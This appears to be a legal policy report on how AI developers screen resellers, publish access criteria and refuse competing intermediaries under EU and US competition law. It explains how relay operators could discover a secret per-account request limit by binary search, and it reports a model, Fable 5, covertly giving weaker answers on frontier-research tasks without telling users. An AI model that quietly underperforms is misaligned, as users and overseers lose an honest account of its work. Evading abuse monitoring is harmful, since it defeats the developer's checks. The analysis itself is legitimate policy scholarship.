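The penalty for having no verifiable criteria may be worse than a damages claim. The block exemption defines selective distribution by its "specified criteria" and allows a supplier using it to forbid sales to unauthorised resellers. A developer that admits resellers without such criteria may therefore have no selective system in the legal sense. It could then lose the exemption for a ban on unapproved resale, which is the term it most needs.

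### European laws that require openness

The EU's Digital Markets Act is the most obvious place to look for a duty to publish. It applies to "gatekeepers", very large firms that the Commission designates because other businesses depend on them to reach customers. Article 6(12) requires a gatekeeper to set and publish fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory conditions of access for business users, including a way to settle disputes out of court.

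But the article covers only app stores, search engines and social networks that the Commission has named in its decisions, not frontier models. The Commission can also designate gatekeepers for cloud computing, but this duty does not extend to cloud services, so designating AWS would not make Amazon publish conditions for reselling the models on Bedrock.

A chatbot that searches the web might count as a search engine. Its business users would then be the websites that want to appear in its answers, so the published conditions would apply to them and would not help a firm that wanted to resell the underlying model. An app directory inside a chatbot is a closer fit, because an integrator could claim open conditions for listing its product there, but those conditions would not cover buying access to the model for its own product.

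The EU's 2019 regulation on platform terms, often called the P2B Regulation, protects businesses that sell to consumers through online intermediaries such as marketplaces and booking sites. The platform must make its terms easy to find, even before a business signs up, and must state its grounds for suspending or removing a seller. It must give reasons for any suspension or removal, and notice before it changes its terms. Regulators enforce these rules. BDK Advokati's *P2B Regulation has teeth* describes an Italian order in November 2025 that made the marketplace Refurbed rewrite its terms, and changes that Booking made in January 2026 to meet a French regulator's deadline.

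The regulation covers very little model access, because a developer that sells Claude to a reseller is a supplier, not a marketplace where the reseller meets consumers, and because most resellers serve businesses. An app directory that connects integrators with consumers might be the exception.

Even this limited protection may shrink, because in November 2025 the Commission proposed repealing most of the regulation. The Commission considered much of the regulation redundant after the Digital Services Act (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The Dutch government's *Non-paper on the repeal of the P2B Regulation in the Digital omnibus* (2026) objected in March that businesses would lose advance notice of new terms and the right to leave because of them. The government also wanted to keep the notice period before a platform ends a contract.

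The member states moved towards that position. In June, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) set out a compromise that would keep some provisions and review them every three years. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Their position would repeal only parts of the regulation, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. Talks cannot start until the European Parliament settles its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, and the regulation still applies for now.

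A full repeal would also disrupt the Digital Markets Act, which takes its definition of a search engine from the 2019 regulation. Göhsl (2026), in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, argues that legislators would have to renegotiate the Act first, and that it needs adapting to AI anyway. That renegotiation would be a natural time to decide whether access to frontier models belongs on the list of services with published conditions, though the current proposals don't require this.

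The Digital Services Act does little for rejected applicants. It requires hosting services, which include cloud computing, to give reasons when they suspend a customer over content that is illegal or breaks their terms. A Bedrock customer that lost its account over prohibited material might be able to rely on this. A firm that was refused an account cannot, because the rule covers only existing customers.

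### American law and its exemptions

The US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally requires federal agencies to publish binding rules, invite comments on proposals and briefly explain why they have denied an application. Courts can overturn arbitrary agency decisions. The Act does not apply to private companies, so an American reseller that Anthropic rejects cannot use it to challenge the decision.

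The Act also has large gaps where the government controls access to models. It exempts military and foreign affairs functions from public comment. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the Commerce Department's export decisions from most of the 1946 Act, including the rules on comment and ordinary court review. The duty to publish general rules still applies, but Lutnick's June letters on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were addressed to one company. The limits on court review help explain why the legal technology firm Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Courts can still hear that claim when they cannot review whether a decision was reasonable.

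The trusted-partner programme is formally voluntary and separate from export licensing, so the 2018 exemption does not obviously cover it. A rejected organisation could argue that officials' working criteria are a statement of general policy, which an agency must publish. The government could answer that the criteria are classified, that developers take part by choice, or that the office in charge only advises the president and is not an agency. If officials have never written the criteria down, there is nothing to publish. A court challenge therefore looks like a poor way to obtain the criteria.

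### The case for publishing

Published criteria let a firm decide whether to apply before it spends money. A small consultancy may need an outside security audit and someone to check who owns its customers. Applying can also take months, as RapidScale's application to resell Claude did. If the developer has an unpublished requirement for experience in regulated industries, a consultancy without that experience will have paid for the audit for nothing.

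Publication also puts applicants on a more equal footing, because some of them usually learn unpublished rules anyway. Stan pointed out that the companies that had read the unpublished White House framework were the big ones, while White House officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Similarly, a large distributor may have a contact at the developer who will explain what the reviewers look for, while a ten-person firm may have only an online form.

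Publication also makes pretexts easier to detect. Suppose a developer refuses ten resellers that also sell a competitor's models, and cites security each time. Each firm sees only its own refusal and may believe the stated reason. If the security conditions and the names of admitted resellers are public, the ten can compare themselves with the firms that got in, and a competition authority can see the pattern without opening an investigation. In the Versailles case, Auto 24 proved discrimination without published criteria, but it had to sue.

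### The case against publishing

The strongest worry about publishing the criteria is that bad applicants will meet them on paper without becoming any safer. How serious this is depends on the criterion. If a dishonest reseller stores access keys securely only because the developer requires it, the keys are still secure, as the developer wanted. Gaming is a problem when the criterion is only a proxy for what the developer cares about. If the limit on Chinese ownership is 50%, for example, a company could reduce its Chinese-held share from 51% to 49% to qualify and still be just as exposed to Chinese intelligence law.

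Anthropic's experience suggests that weak checks help companies evade an ownership rule more than knowing the threshold does. Anthropic published its majority-ownership rule in September 2025, and the Chinese companies that reportedly got around it used subsidiaries' accounts and employees' personal subscriptions, apparently without changing their ownership structure. The evidence is incomplete, because the press would have been less likely to report on a parent company that quietly cut its stake in a subsidiary to 49%.

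Secrecy is easier to justify for the signals that reveal misuse. Anthropic caught distillation campaigns partly because near-identical prompts arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts. An operator who knows how similar prompts must be to trigger an alarm can vary them just enough to avoid it.

Even so, a fixed secret limit may not stay secret from the people it is meant to catch. If a developer closes any account that sends more than a certain number of requests a day, somewhere between one and a million, a relay operator can send half a million from one account, see whether it survives, and halve the remaining range with each new account. About 20 accounts are enough to find the exact limit, and one relay network had more than 20,000. An honest reseller with a single account learns the limit only by crossing it. The developer can make the limit harder to find by varying it at random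 or delaying closures, so that the operator cannot tell which test failed.

Admission criteria are harder to discover by trial and error than limits on requests. Each attempt takes a new company and perhaps months of waiting, so a secret rule about who may become a reseller would stay secret longer. Honest applicants would also take longer to learn what it requires.

Opponents also change their methods, and a developer may fear that publishing its rules will stop it from responding quickly. Under the 2019 platform regulation, a platform must normally give at least 15 days' notice of new terms, but it may change them at once to meet an unforeseen and imminent danger from fraud, malware or other cybersecurity risks. A developer could promise resellers the same notice, with the same exception, and explain any emergency change afterwards. It could then still react quickly, and resellers could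 see when and how often it had used the exception.

### Middle courses

The developer could publish its criteria and keep its detection methods confidential. Resellers would know that they must not supply relay services and must investigate unusual use, but not which patterns the developer monitors. De Mooy recommends a similar split for government reviews of models, in which officials would update a public screen as technology changes and keep the tests behind it classified. With this approach, a developer could in practice refuse resellers because of a hidden signal rather than a published criterion. It can guard against this by treating a signal as a reason to ask questions, and refusing only when the answers show a breach of a published rule.

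Giving reasons only to the applicant reveals less than publishing them, and it helps the honest firms that most need help. Where most refusals are mistakes, as in the earlier screening example, many rejected firms could correct the record if they knew that an ownership document was missing. A front company could also use the reasons to return with a better-disguised owner. The developer can limit this risk by naming the criterion and withholding the evidence. For example, "Your majority owner appears to be in an unsupported region" gives an honest firm enough to respond to without revealing which payment record exposed the owner.

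Giving reasons privately does little to expose discrimination, because each applicant sees only their own file. An independent reviewer could have access to all the files, the confidential criteria and the reasons for each decision, and would not need to examine every case. If one refusal in 20 broke the developer's own rules, a random sample of 60 refusals would include at least one of these about 95% of the time. To recognise it, the reviewer would need to understand both ownership chains and the trade in model access.

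The developer would probably choose and pay the reviewer, as companies do with auditors, and the reviewer might hesitate to criticise a client. It would help to publish how many refusals were made under each criterion and how many the reviewer found unjustified. This would reveal few of the developer's secrets, because a count of refusals on ownership grounds does not show how it traced the owners.

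These arrangements work best together. A developer can publish its conditions about fitness, share its detection methods only with its reviewer, and give each rejected firm a short reason. It can also keep its planned numbers of resellers private, as *Auto 24* allows, provided that it has written them down.

### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic publishes its ownership rule and partner tiers but not its criteria for resellers, though it may send applicants a full list in confidence.

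If Anthropic's market share is at or below 30% and the rest of the contract qualifies for the exemption, it must have a list of criteria but does not have to publish it. The "sole discretion" in its Partner Network agreement is not a specified criterion, because it lets Anthropic decide on any basis and leaves a court nothing to verify. This matters little for the Partner Network, which gives no right to resell. But if the reseller programme also relies on sole discretion and has no written criteria, Anthropic would have trouble showing that it runs a selective system.

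RapidScale's "highly selective initial cohort" raises the same problem. If Anthropic had set a limit for the pilot, the safest evidence would be a table with a date and a number, like the one the Land Rover importer produced. If reviewers stopped when they felt the cohort was large enough, there would be nothing to verify.

Above the 30% ceiling, the same document would also have to connect each condition to a risk from the model and show that Anthropic applied it to everyone, including large distributors. Under the better reading of the law, publishing would still be optional, but it would be the easiest way to prove that the conditions were the same for all. Anthropic would lose little by publishing its security, customer-check and ownership conditions for resellers, because the most sensitive of them, the ownership rule, is already public.

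Anthropic could also state which method it uses for indirect stakes and commit to telling rejected resellers which condition they failed. If it worries about helping front companies, it could withhold the reason when it has evidence of false documents. It could still refuse anyone who failed the conditions, but it would be harder to refuse a qualified reseller for a reason it would prefer not to give.

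### The trusted-partner list

The American government's list would do surprisingly well under *Auto 24*, because anyone holding the June annex for Mythos 5 could check whether Lutnick had named an organisation in it. The Land Rover importer won that case with a similar table, which it never had to justify.

That standard is too weak for a government. A car dealer rejected by Land Rover can try another manufacturer, and competition gives manufacturers a reason to choose dealers sensibly. An organisation that officials leave off the list may lose early access to several developers' models at once and has nobody else to ask. De Mooy says the list is in essence an industrial policy without accountability and warns that smaller firms, researchers and civil society groups will never have the standing to negotiate a place on it.

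The case for secrecy is also stronger here, because the evidence against an applicant may come from intelligence agencies. But protecting that evidence does not justify hiding the criteria, such as the rule that water utilities can qualify or that a security firm must show it can keep a model away from its other clients.

De Mooy wants the government to explain its decisions in writing, redact only what national security requires, and allow appeals to a different government authority. De Mooy notes that regulated companies already have such rights in pharmaceuticals, aviation and export controls. An inspector general, who investigates an agency from within and can already read classified files, could plausibly review refused partners' cases. Annual figures on applications, refusals and the main reasons for refusal would let Congress see whether, for example, the government accepted nearly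 all large banks but refused nearly all community banks.

An intermediary on the list also needs to know whether it may use the model for customers that are not. Officials could publish this rule without helping an adversary. If they don't, a security firm that serves 200 rural hospitals would have to guess, and it could lose its own place on the list if it guessed wrong.

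## Can a developer refuse an intermediary that competes with it?

A developer can usually refuse an intermediary that competes with it. Firms in Europe and the United States are generally free to choose their customers, and they can lawfully refuse to supply a company because it is a competitor. The exceptions mostly concern firms with great market power, and they matter more as developers begin to compete with the integrators they supply. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude to companies that make coding tools and also sells its own coding tool, Claude Code.

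### How Windsurf lost Claude

Windsurf made a coding tool that ran by default on its own adapted version of Claude. On 5 May 2025, the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf, after talks about a price of $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would cut off access to several Claude models within five days, as Ramzanali and Rajan recount.

In a notice to users, now published as Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), Windsurf said it had been "continuously willing to pay for the capacity". It could get some Claude capacity from other providers, but not enough. Free users lost the affected Claude models unless they supplied their own Anthropic access key, and Windsurf cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to encourage users to switch. Some users left for competing tools.

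An Anthropic spokesperson said the decision would save capacity for "sustainable partnerships". On 5 June Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said more bluntly that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025), Kaplan also mentioned limited computing resources. The two reasons are compatible, since a shortage would explain why Anthropic cut somebody's supply and the reported sale to OpenAI explains why it chose Windsurf.

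OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July, partly because Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI would have given Microsoft access to Windsurf's technology, according to *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and licensed its technology for $2.4 billion. Three days later, on 14 July, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, announced that it had bought the rest of the company. By 16 July, Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4, a newer model than the ones they had lost. Cognition's products also compete with Claude Code, so Anthropic seems to have objected to OpenAI owning Windsurf rather than to a competing coding tool.

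### Blocking an integrator's customer

In January 2026 Anthropic blocked staff at xAI, the developer of the Grok models, from writing code with Claude through the coding tool Cursor, but did not block Cursor, the integrator. xAI co-founder Tony Wu told staff that, according to Cursor, Anthropic was enforcing a new policy against "all its major competitors". VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses* connected the block to Anthropic's commercial terms, which forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product or train a competing model. Anthropic had revoked OpenAI's own access in August 2025, after OpenAI reportedly used Claude to benchmark its models and test their responses on safety.

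The xAI block is easier to defend than the Windsurf cut-off, because Anthropic could point to a published term and the block affected only the firm accused of breaking it. Ramzanali and Rajan consider the block an abuse of Anthropic's position as a gatekeeper, since it excluded a customer of Anthropic's own customer. But every check on onward customers does this, including the ones meant to stop relay services, so the reason for the block matters more than how far down the chain it reaches.

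A bigger problem is the term's broad wording. Taken literally, a ban on building "a competing product" covers Cursor, which competes with Claude Code but kept its access to Claude. If a developer supplies many firms that break a term, it can enforce the term against only the ones it dislikes.

### What Anthropic limited in Fable 5

In June 2026, The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap* reported that Anthropic was throttling its new Mythos model for certain tasks while building apps that compete with its largest customers. The limit was narrower than a restriction on anyone making a competing app.

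The model was Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quoted the original description of the limit from Anthropic's safety documentation (Willison, 2026). It targeted work on building frontier models, such as the systems that prepare and run a model's training on large amounts of data, the software that spreads training across many machines, and the design of AI chips. Fable would give weaker answers to such requests without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

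After a day of protest, Anthropic made the limit visible but did not remove it. In its apps, an older Claude model now answers flagged requests and the user sees a notice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that a request sent by another company's software gets a refusal with a reason, unless that company has chosen to have the older model answer. Anthropic said it had hidden the limit at first because users can probe a visible safeguard, which therefore takes longer to make robust (Willison).

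A firm that makes a coding assistant or a design app would rarely ask for any of this work. Some developers feared that Anthropic would extend the limit to ordinary features of AI apps, but there is no evidence that it did. The secrecy was still a serious matter for competition, because a customer that gets a deliberately poor answer may blame its own prompt instead of going to another supplier, as it could after a refusal.

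The Decoder's better evidence about competing products concerned Figma and Canva, which make design software. Anthropic asked both companies to be partners weeks before it launched its own tool, Claude Design. Shortly before release, it added so many features that the tool competed directly with their products. Figma withdrew, and its chief executive, Dylan Field, said Anthropic was "not consistently candid". Anthropic did not cut off anyone's access in that episode, so the law on refusing supply would not have helped Figma.

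### Is any developer dominant?

Article 102, the EU's ban on abuse of dominance, restricts refusals only by dominant firms. The European Court of Justice presumes dominance at a market share of 50%, barring exceptional circumstances, and the EU courts have upheld a finding of dominance against British Airways, whose share was just under 40%. By the Menlo Ventures estimate discussed earlier, Anthropic has 40%, close to British Airways' share, and OpenAI has 27%, well below it.

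A 40% share is weaker evidence of dominance in a market where customers switch quickly. OpenAI had half of this market at the end of 2023 and lost nearly half of that share in two years. The European Commission normally treats two years of market power as long enough for dominance, and it isn't clear that any developer has had it for that long. Ramzanali and Rajan warn of a "serial monopoly", in which each leader has monopoly power only for the months after a major release. Each leader could do lasting damage to the firms that depend on it, but it would be hard to show that any of them was dominant under European law.

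Anthropic's position has probably strengthened since. Its annualised revenue grew fivefold in five months to nearly $50 billion by June 2026, according to The Decoder. OpenAI is a weaker candidate. Cursor's chief executive said in August that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor users' traffic.

Some national laws protect dependent customers even when the supplier is not dominant. German law forbids a firm from unfairly hindering another that depends on it and has no reasonable alternative. In 1975 Germany's highest civil court accepted that a sports shop could depend on the ski maker Rossignol, because customers expected a good shop to stock its skis. The maker of a German coding tool could make a similar argument about Claude, but the case would be harder to win if the tool's users could easily choose another model from a menu.

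### Newspapers and charging points

If a developer is dominant, whether it can lawfully refuse a competitor also depends on how badly that competitor needs the model. The strict test comes from *Bronner* (1998). The publisher of an Austrian daily newspaper with under 4% of national circulation wanted its much larger competitor, Mediaprint, to deliver the paper for a fee through the country's only nationwide home-delivery network. The European Court of Justice held that a refusal would be an abuse only if it was likely to eliminate all competition from the firm asking, had no objective justification, and concerned a service that was indispensable because it had no actual or potential substitute.

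The publisher could sell its paper by post, in shops and at kiosks, so Mediaprint's home-delivery network did not look indispensable. Being too small to afford its own network did not prove otherwise. The publisher would have had to show that a second network would be uneconomic even for a newspaper as large as Mediaprint's.

*Android Auto* (2025) concerned Google's system for displaying phone apps on a car's screen. Enel X, part of an Italian energy group, had an app for finding and booking electric car charging points. Google refused to make the app work with Android Auto, citing security and the effort of creating a template, the standard layout that each type of app needs. Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €100 million.

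The Court of Justice held that a rejected firm need not prove indispensability when the dominant firm developed its platform for others to use as well as itself. In that case, refusing access can be an abuse even if the platform only makes the other firm's app more attractive to consumers. The competition authority must still show that the refusal could harm competition, but the rejected firm still being in business does not disprove this.

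The distinction makes sense because forcing Mediaprint to open a network it had built for its own papers would have given firms less reason to build such networks. Google had already invited other companies onto its platform, so a duty to admit one more was a smaller burden.

Older cases also protect existing customers. In *Commercial Solvents* (1974), the Court found that a chemical company had abused its dominance when it stopped supplying an Italian firm with the raw material for a tuberculosis drug because it had decided to make the drug itself. A dominant developer that launched a coding tool and then cut off a competing one would be in much the same position.

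### Which test fits a model sold through an API

A model that any business can reach through an API looks much more like Android Auto than like a private delivery network. The developer built the API to sell access, publishes instructions for using it and invites firms to build products on it.

After *Android Auto*, a developer would have a weak defence in arguing that its terms always banned competing products and so it never opened the model to competitors. Google, too, had opened its system only to certain kinds of app, and charging apps were not among them. The developer could more promisingly argue that each request to a model uses scarce computing power, whereas a template is a one-time expense. But the Court allowed Google to ask for appropriate payment, and a model developer already charges by use.

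A case about Windsurf would have depended on which test applied. Windsurf could offer its users Gemini and had some Claude capacity from other providers, so Claude was not indispensable and the claim would have failed under *Bronner*. Under *Android Auto*, Windsurf could have argued that Claude made its product more attractive and pointed to the users who left. It would still have needed to prove that Anthropic was dominant in June 2025, which would have been difficult.

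*Bronner* applies to models that a developer keeps for itself. Mythos 5 is harder to place, because Anthropic supplies it only to selected partners. Anthropic developed the model partly for others to use, which favours applying *Android Auto*, but it opened access for a specific defensive purpose. A court would probably be reluctant to turn a programme for protecting critical software into a general duty to supply.

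### Security as a justification

Even a dominant firm may refuse with an objective justification. In *Android Auto* the Court accepted that Google could refuse if a template would compromise the security or integrity of the platform, or if making one was technically impossible. Otherwise Google had to develop one within a reasonable time. The firm must support its justification with evidence, and a general worry about misuse is not enough.

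European courts have been wary of dominant firms that cite safety to justify excluding competitors. Hilti, which made nail guns, argued in a 1991 case that it had to keep customers from using other companies' nails because the nails were dangerous. The court answered that policing dangerous products was a matter for the public authorities and noted that Hilti had never complained to them. A model developer has a better argument, since it is guarding against misuse of its own product and few public rules cover the danger. But a court may be just as suspicious of a developer that calls a competitor unsafe to supply and has never reported the concern to any authority.

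OpenAI had better evidence in its dispute with Cursor. SpaceX, which had taken over xAI in February 2026, completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November, the longest notice its contract allowed. According to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, OpenAI said that Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI under Musk's ownership and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had broken OpenAI's terms. The admission concerned using OpenAI's models to generate training data, which Musk called standard practice in the industry (AI Central's *Access Revoked*).

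A sworn admission is much stronger evidence than a suspicion, and this one concerned the misuse OpenAI feared. Cursor was also already developing competing models under its new owner. *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Cursor had released Grok 4.5, built with SpaceX's AI division, in July.

Even so, OpenAI might have failed the necessity test. On 2 December it agreed to keep supplying Cursor, by then called Grok Build, in return for stronger protections on how SpaceX uses its models and their answers. Neither company has described them. If the protections work, a complete cut-off was more than the danger required, and a court would have asked why OpenAI did not propose them in August. OpenAI could answer that SpaceX accepted them only because it faced a cut-off.

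A shortage of capacity can also justify limiting supply. During the 1973 oil crisis, BP cut deliveries to an occasional buyer in the Netherlands more sharply than to its regular customers, and the Court of Justice held in 1978 that it was entitled to do so. That ruling would help a developer that favoured long-standing customers in a shortage. It would not have helped Anthropic much with Windsurf, a regular customer that had offered to pay.

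To justify a refusal on security grounds, a developer would need a record, made before the refusal, that identified a particular danger, connected it to the intermediary's access and explained why a narrower measure would not work. Narrower measures include blocking certain employees, limiting the volume of answers and withholding only the newest model. A developer that cites a fear of distillation should have evidence of it, such as a surge in near-identical prompts from the intermediary's accounts.

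### The American starting point

American courts start from *Colgate* (1919), in which the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer may decide whom to deal with as long as it does not aim to create or maintain a monopoly. A developer can therefore refuse a competitor for purely commercial reasons unless it has monopoly power or is close to getting it. US judges have usually required a larger market share to find monopoly power than European courts require to find dominance. In a 1945 opinion about the aluminium producer Alcoa, the appeals court thought 90% was enough, doubted that 60% was, and was certain that 33% was not.

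The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985). A company that owned three of the four ski areas in Aspen ended a joint lift ticket it had long offered with the owner of the fourth. It even refused to sell lift tickets to its competitor at full price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the company, which had given up sales and its customers' goodwill without a convincing business reason.

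In *Trinko* (2004) the Court kept that exception narrow. Verizon, a telephone company, had a statutory duty to let competitors use its network, and a customer of one competitor complained that Verizon had served those competitors badly. The Court refused to treat this as an antitrust violation. It observed that Verizon had never dealt with these competitors voluntarily, that forced sharing can discourage investment, and that judges are badly placed to set the price and terms of supply. It described *Aspen Skiing* as at or near the outer boundary of antitrust liability.

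Windsurf's complaint resembles *Aspen Skiing* in some ways, because Anthropic had supplied Windsurf voluntarily and then refused its money. But in 2013 a federal appeals court ruled on Microsoft's withdrawal of a Windows interface from the maker of a competing word processor, and held that such a refusal is illegal only if the firm sacrificed short-term profit to exclude its competitor. If Anthropic was short of computing power, it could sell Windsurf's share to another customer without losing profit. A genuine shortage would therefore be a better defence in the United States than in Europe.

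The closest American precedent for a ban on competing products is a 2021 ruling on Facebook's refusal to let competing apps use its interfaces. The judge ruled that having such a policy was not unlawful in general. Cutting off particular apps that already had access might have been unlawful, but the government sued too late to challenge those cases. An American developer would therefore do better to publish its policy on competitors early than to supply them and cut them off later.

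Non-price conditions that a customer accepts are agreements, so they fall under Section 1 of the Sherman Act and are judged by their effect on competition. The challenger must first show substantial harm to competition in a defined market. The supplier must then offer a benefit to competition, such as better service, and a developer could present security as part of the quality of its service. The challenger can still win by showing that a less restrictive condition would achieve the same benefit. Few challengers would get past the first step, because a supplier without market power can rarely harm a whole market through its own contracts.

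### Should developers have to deal?

In *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets* (2024), Zapata Sevilla argued that the law should set a strict standard for forcing a developer to share its model. The argument draws on Nicolas Petit's view that the largest technology companies hold monopolies in their core businesses but compete hard for new ones. For example, Microsoft's investment in OpenAI let it challenge Google in search. If courts compelled access too early, these companies would have less reason to invest in such challenges.

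Zapata Sevilla accepts that access could become a real problem if the market tipped towards one proprietary model. The danger is greatest for frontier models that serve the general public, since smaller and specialised models are cheaper to make and open models give integrators another choice. The article's argument is a good reason to hesitate before ordering a developer to share a model it has never sold. It is less persuasive when the developer has already supplied the customer at its own price, because continuing to do so hardly reduces the reward for building the model. *Android Auto*, decided six months after the article appeared, has moved European law towards requiring access.

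The American law professor Jonathan Barnett goes further, arguing against intervention in generative AI markets before there is evidence of harm. On this view, heavy investment, new entrants and partnerships between start-ups and large companies are signs of healthy competition, and an authority that acts on predicted harm may stop arrangements that benefit customers. The cut-offs offer some support for this view. Windsurf's users could turn to Gemini, OpenAI and SpaceX settled their dispute in about three months, and the market leader changed between 2023 and 2025.

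But Windsurf got Claude back only after OpenAI's deal to buy it had collapsed, so it is not clear that competition constrained Anthropic. A start-up that loses its supplier with five days' notice may also fail before an authority finishes collecting evidence, so waiting is riskier for that firm than for the market as a whole.

Ramzanali and Rajan, writing for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, want the United States to legislate now. Their draft statute would bar developers from discriminating unreasonably between similarly situated customers in price, access, speed, reliability or the model versions offered. The rule would cover a developer's own products and the companies it has invested in. A developer could still charge more for faster service, but it could not reserve scarce computing power for its affiliates or use a customer's confidential business information to compete with that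 customer. Developers would also have to publish their policies on refusing service.

Under the draft's sensible security exceptions, a developer could refuse companies that a foreign adversary controls, companies on American sanctions, export-control or security-risk lists, and anyone it needed to refuse in order to prevent malicious, fraudulent or illegal activity. The draft borrows its definition of foreign control from the 2024 law on TikTok, under which a 20% stake held by people or companies based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea is enough. The exception would therefore allow a stricter rule on Chinese owners than Anthropic's 50% test.

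The exceptions fit American competitors less well. An engineer at xAI who openly uses Claude to write code is breaking Anthropic's terms, but probably isn't doing anything malicious or illegal. The rule might therefore require Anthropic to serve xAI. That would be reasonable for ordinary programming, but much less so if xAI used Claude's answers to train Grok. The draft would be better with an explicit exception for distillation.

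The draft rule also leaves room to argue about who is "similarly situated". Ramzanali and Rajan say it would have protected Windsurf, but Anthropic could reply that a company about to belong to OpenAI is not similarly situated to an independent one. And because the draft has no size threshold, it would bind even a start-up with a dozen customers. A rule limited to the largest developers, with a minimum notice period for existing customers, would address most of the harm in the Windsurf case with less burden on developers.

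### Telling a safety criterion from a pretext

Under any rule, somebody has to decide whether a developer that cites safety means it. Timing is a useful clue but easy to overrate. A cut-off a few weeks after a takeover report looks commercial, but a takeover can also create the safety risk. OpenAI had no reason to worry about what SpaceX would do with Cursor's access until SpaceX was buying Cursor. Timing is most useful as evidence against explanations unrelated to the takeover. If capacity had been Anthropic's only concern, the collapse of OpenAI's purchase would not have mattered.

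Anthropic has not treated all competitors alike. Kaplan found it odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, yet Anthropic sells it through Google and Amazon, which make competing models and have each invested billions in Anthropic. In August 2026, when OpenAI announced its break with Cursor, Anthropic promised to increase the computing power for Claude in Cursor, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*. By then Cursor belonged to the company that owned xAI, and Anthropic had blocked xAI's staff in January.

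Anthropic may have had good reasons, such as contractual protections or a judgment that serving Cursor's users was different from serving xAI's engineers. But SpaceX had also become an important supplier. By May it was renting a large amount of computing capacity to Anthropic, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, reportedly for $1.25 billion a month (Clubic). A developer that refuses one competitor as a danger but supplies another that it depends on should expect to explain why it treats them differently.

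The routes a developer leaves open also help show why it cut off a competitor. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reported that when OpenAI announced the Cursor cut-off, developers could still use their own OpenAI keys inside the tool or go through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. Anthropic had also let Windsurf's users bring their own keys. In both cases the competitor's software would still handle the model's answers. If the danger was that a competitor would collect those answers, each cut-off removed only part of it. OpenAI and Anthropic may have thought a smaller volume was safe enough, but neither said so.

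The hardest test for a developer is how it treats its own products compared with competing ones. In early 2026 Anthropic stopped customers from using flat-fee Claude subscriptions through outside coding tools, while Claude Code still worked with them. A company engineer cited bugs that Anthropic could not diagnose, which is a plausible technical reason. In April the head of Claude Code, Boris Cherny, said Anthropic was putting "our customers using our products and API" first (Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026)). In May Anthropic allowed subscriptions to be used with outside tools again, but with a separate monthly credit (Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026)).

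Anthropic has no general duty to give competitors a discount. But one user estimated that a month of Claude Code usage on a subscription costing at most $200 could cost more than $1,000 at API prices. A competing tool that has to pay API prices cannot match the subscription's price. If Anthropic were dominant, Europe's rules against squeezing competitors between a high wholesale price and a low retail price could apply, regardless of what it said about bugs.

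The limit on Fable 5 raises the same issue about safety. Anthropic said it was concerned that Fable could speed up developers that lack comparable safeguards. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the hidden version strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic still let itself use its best model for frontier research. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, accepted that Anthropic's motives might be partly competitive but considered them legitimate.

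That view is fair for a firm without market power, which can turn away competitors without a safety reason. A dominant firm's stated reason would have to explain the limit it chose. Anthropic's own exemption makes sense if its safeguards are better than other developers', but then a competitor with equally good safeguards should be able to qualify. Anthropic already planned a similar route for biology, where vetted users would get capabilities that Fable withholds from the public. Offering this route to AI developers, with published safeguard requirements, would show that the limit depends on safety rather than on who is asking.

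## Can developers agree on common criteria or share lists of barred intermediaries?

An intermediary that one developer refuses can apply to another. Suppose three developers each use the check from the earlier screening example, which refuses 90% of bad applicants and 5% of good ones. If the same 1,000 firms apply to all three, 20 of them bad, and the developers' mistakes are unrelated, about five bad firms will get a model from at least one developer. If all three rejected any firm that one of them refused, almost none would.

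That agreement would also shut about 140 of the 980 good firms out of all three models, whereas separate decisions would shut out practically none. The difference would be smaller in practice, because developers look at similar documents and would tend to make the same mistakes. But a reseller that Anthropic wrongly refuses can usually sell GPT models or Gemini instead. Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took 88% of business spending on model APIs in 2025. A reseller refused by all three would therefore have little to sell.

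A developer that refuses someone access on its own mainly risks breaking the rules on monopoly and dominance, which may not apply to any developer yet. An agreement with a competitor falls under Section 1 of the Sherman Act and Article 101, which apply even to companies that are not dominant.

Developers do not break either law just by adopting similar rules. The US Supreme Court held in *Twombly* (2007) that an antitrust claim based on parallel conduct also needs facts that suggest an agreement. Anthropic's revised ownership policy and OpenAI's approval rule for routers took effect eight days apart in November 2026, but the timing alone does not prove an agreement, and the rules differ.

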